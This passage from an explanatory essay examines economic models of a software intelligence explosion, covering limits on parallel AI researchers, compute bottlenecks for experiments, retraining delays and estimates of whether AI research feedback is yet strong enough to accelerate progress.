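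Five years matters to anyone planning for AI, but it is a small effect for a change so drastic that, with λ at 0.1, a thousandfold increase in research effort only doubles the pace. The forecast moves so little partly because the model has other sources of progress, such as larger training budgets, which λ doesn't directly affect. Another reason is that much of the time before full automation passes before AI can multiply the research workforce by thousands. The date of full automation is therefore a poor test of how much λ matters afterwards, when the number of AI researchers could grow most.

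Forethought's 2025 simulation covers that later period. It starts when AI has fully automated AI research and keeps the number of chips fixed. Forethought runs it many times with different values for four quantities:

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First boost to the pace of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
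| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of parallel labour (λ × 0.5) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In about 60% of the runs, AI makes more than three years of progress in one year, and in about 20% it makes more than ten. Forethought calls the effect of parallel labour the least important of the four quantities, although it does change how quickly progress accelerates. If the returns to research are 2.5, software has to double five or six times before the pace of progress doubles when λ is 0.6, and about eleven times when λ is 0.3.

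The returns to research matter more, because they determine whether progress accelerates at all. Forethought derives its middle value of 1.2 from image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. It doubles this figure to 2.8, because better training can produce more capable AI as well as cheaper AI, and raises it to 4 to include improvements made after training. It then lowers the figure to 3 because there would be no new chips for experiments, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for methods that work only on larger machines, and to 1.2 because returns will probably have fallen by 2030.

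Each adjustment is reasonable, but most are guesses. If the second one had been 1.2 instead of about 1.45, the final figure would have been just above 0.9, and the middle case would have been a fizzle. The uncertainty about λ is less serious than the uncertainty about these adjustments.

### Is there a ceiling on useful researchers?

Every forecast described so far assumes that adding enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. A lower λ increases the number of researchers needed but doesn't limit the pace they can reach. With λ at 0.4, a project with 10^15 times as many researchers makes progress a million times as fast.

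Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that adding researchers can't speed up progress without limit. For example, a factory that makes robots couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers joined the project. They would need to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test more changes at once, but without one, extra engineers can't eliminate the wait.

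Trammell therefore adds a ceiling to the standard model. The ceiling depends on "parallelization technology", which includes anything that helps researchers divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results, such as the simulator or Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents. Useful research effort is then the supply of researchers or the number this technology can put to use, whichever is smaller. Researchers above the ceiling add nothing until the technology improves.

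The outcome depends on how quickly the ceiling rises, and there are three possible cases:

- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the standard forecast still holds.
- If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technological frontier, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

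In Forethought's hypothetical example, the first doubling of efficiency takes two months. Each later doubling takes 1.5 times as many research papers as the last, while the number of AIs doubles. If all the AIs are useful, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Suppose instead that the number of useful AIs grows only 1.6-fold with each doubling of efficiency. Each doubling then takes 6% less time than the last, and efficiency becomes infinite after 32 months. If the number of useful AIs grows only 1.5-fold, every doubling takes two months for as long as the pattern lasts.

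#### Why AI research would have a ceiling

Trammell gives two reasons. One is the serial depth of experiments, meaning that some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Faster chips can shorten the wait for each result, but extra chips can't remove it. A project also can't avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once, because even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models.

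The other reason is that researchers have to coordinate. A million AIs are useful only if they can find different things to do, learn from each other's results and combine their work. Because AIs can share knowledge so easily, Trammell expects that switching from human to AI researchers could raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. Continuing to multiply the number of AIs may still lead to the higher ceiling being reached.

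The argument for some ceiling on useful parallel research is convincing, because even unlimited staff could not finish a training run in a second. It is much less clear whether the ceiling is low enough to matter. If AI research could usefully absorb a billion copies, a company would run out of chips before it reached the ceiling. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than a shortage of ways to use them. If so, we can learn little about the ceiling from history, because human researchers have rarely reached it.

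Trammell also points out that automation could speed up research without adding researchers, because each AI could become more intelligent and AIs won't leave to start a rival company. Developers might also learn to make copies think in more varied ways than people do. Today's copies are too similar, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

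#### How to measure it

Trammell proposes estimating the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time. The problem could be making NanoGPT, a small language model, faster to train. Researchers could then see at what group size the agents start to repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination software raises that number. The time limit matters because a long experiment would also measure how quickly the easy improvements run out.

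Another approach is to look at the improvements people have made to NanoGPT's training. If most of them work independently, a larger team could have found them at the same time. If many help only when combined with earlier ones, people probably had to find them in order.

Forecasters could learn a lot from either study for the resources it would take, though the results might make research look easier to parallelise than it is. Small models train quickly, so agents can test many ideas in a day, but researchers who need to know whether an idea works in the largest models may have to wait weeks.

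### Do experiments limit progress more than researchers do?

Even an unlimited number of perfectly coordinated AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas, and in a software-only explosion the number of chips doesn't grow. This limit is separate from λ, because it would apply even to a single researcher who thought infinitely fast.

Economists often describe two inputs that need each other with this formula:

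pace of progress = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is computing power for experiments, L is researchers' labour, and both start at 1. The exponent ρ (rho) describes how easily one can replace the other. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes √(K × L), so with K fixed, the rate of progress grows as the square root of labour, without limit. If ρ is negative, that rate has a cap, because L^ρ falls towards zero as labour grows, leaving only the term for computing power.

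| Increase in labour, with computing power fixed | Pace if ρ = 0 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 10 times | 4.9 times |
| 1 million times | 1,000 times | 24 times | 5.6 times |
| Unlimited | no cap | 32 times | 5.7 times |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a cap of about 30 times today's pace in the example. Epoch AI has used a value of −0.4, from a study of American factories, to argue that a software-only explosion would soon stall. Most economic estimates lie between −1.2 and −0.15, which would cap the pace at between 2 and 100 times today's.

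#### Forethought's reply

Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, doubts that estimates from factories apply to AI research. They come from cases where the ratio of workers to machines changed about twofold, but an intelligence explosion could change it a millionfold. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers more intelligent. Over time, companies adapt their working methods to the inputs they have, and fast-thinking AIs might reorganise research this way in days or weeks.

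AI researchers could also get more out of their chips by testing ideas on smaller models, stopping unpromising experiments early and catching mistakes before running anything, none of which has a real equivalent in a factory. Davidson finds it implausible that unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, which rules out values below about −0.3. He considers −0.2 to 0 the most likely range.

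Within that range, the cap hardly matters until AI supplies around 100,000 times as much research labour as people do. Even so, Davidson gives only a 10–40% chance that, in less than a year, software alone could improve AI as much as a 100,000-fold increase in training computation would.

The hardest disagreement is about what counts as an experiment. Better algorithms let researchers train a model of a given ability with less computing power, so the same chips can run more experiments. But if researchers have to test their ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, better algorithms don't allow more experiments, because the best models grow to use up the savings. Forethought replies that the number of such experiments the world's chips could run fell over the previous ten years, as the largest training runs grew faster than the chip supply, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good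 evidence against a strict limit but weaker evidence against a partial one, since the number of researchers grew quickly over the same period and may have made up for the drop in experiments.

#### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour and computing power replace each other in AI research, using data they collected on staff, wages and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If chips become cheaper relative to staff, a company that can replace staff with chips will buy a lot more chips. Economists call the strength of this response the elasticity of substitution. There is a cap only if the elasticity is below 1. The example with a cap of 32 corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.83.

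Their answer depends on how they define the use of computing power. If research needs computing power of any kind, the elasticity is 2.58. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies shifted their spending towards it. If research instead needs experiments close to the size of the best models, the elasticity is −0.10. The cost of such experiments rose much faster than wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on them, as if they had no alternative.

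A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless they can run more experiments.

Whitfill and Wu show how much this matters for the explosion condition:

- If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ to be above 1, as before.
- If it is exactly 1, λ counts only in part. When labour and computing power matter equally, φ plus half of λ has to be above 1.
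- If it is below 1, φ alone has to be above 1.

If φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.7, an explosion occurs in the first case, where the sum is 1.2, but not in the second, where it is 0.85. The third condition is implausible because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion by themselves.

The data are too weak to choose between the estimates. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and the staff numbers include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of the computing power for research and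 development and final training runs took 10%. The size of the ratio doesn't affect the results as long as it stays constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote the 2026 paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

### Waiting for the next model

Some improvements only help once the project has trained a new model, and training the most capable models takes months. Forethought argues that these waits would delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Suppose a training run takes two months and better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient. The project could use a factor of three of that gain to shorten the run to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to make the model more capable. If each run is shorter than the last, progress can keep accelerating.

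One version of Forethought's 2025 simulation accounts for retraining time. Whenever the pace of software progress doubles, training has to take half as long, so the project gives up one doubling of its software to shorten it. If the pace would otherwise have doubled after five doublings of software, it now doubles after six. The results barely change. The chance of making three years of progress in one year is 57% with retraining and 56% without it. Retraining doesn't lower the chance, because the same adjustment also softens the slowdown at the end, when progress is slower and the project can use longer training runs.

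This version may underestimate the problem, because it lets training runs keep getting shorter at the same price. The shortest efficient time for a run falls only with the square root of the amount of arithmetic, so a run that already took the minimum of 25 days would need about 1/625 as much arithmetic to finish in one day. Improving a model without retraining it would reduce the problem.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the wait as a delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting gain in research. The delay covers training, evaluating and deploying a new system. Suppose each generation of AI makes research four times as productive. With a delay of six months, productivity rises 16-fold in a year. With a delay of one month, it rises about 17 million-fold, if the fourfold gains continue for that long. A company that spends an extra month testing each model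 before using it for research could therefore slow takeoff more than a large change in λ would.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

In 2026, several economists examined whether AI progress already meets the conditions for an explosion. Tadepalli objects to treating research effort as a single quantity, because that implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per chip on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the tasks that AI can't do, while if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks.

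Tadepalli estimates the returns to research at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. An explosion requires both to be above 1, and the plausible range for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli drew values at random from the ranges for all the inputs, 49% of the draws produced an explosion. That figure isn't the probability of an explosion, partly because the model leaves out any shortage of chips for experiments or training. Better data on how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result. λ isn't among the inputs because the growth rates already include its effect.

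Cunningham and colleagues use a different measure of AI capability, an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. They calculate that an explosion would require each one-point rise in the index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. The feedback loop is therefore not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it has been getting stronger. The engineers' reports may be unreliable, since people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

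Cunningham and colleagues also describe how an acceleration could start and then stop. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each take half the computing power, and AI gets much better at improving one of them. Progress speeds up for a while, but even if that process ends up needing no computing power, the total required only halves. This is Amdahl's law applied to research, so a few months of accelerating progress would not prove that an explosion had begun.

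These calculations mostly keep the number of chips fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds the effects of progress in one field on research in others, and of economic growth on research budgets. In a simple simulation where AI automates all software research but only 5% of research in other fields, growth becomes infinite within six years. The extra feedback can make up for weak returns in software alone. But much of this feedback depends on new factories and equipment, so it could do little to speed up a takeoff that lasted only a few months.
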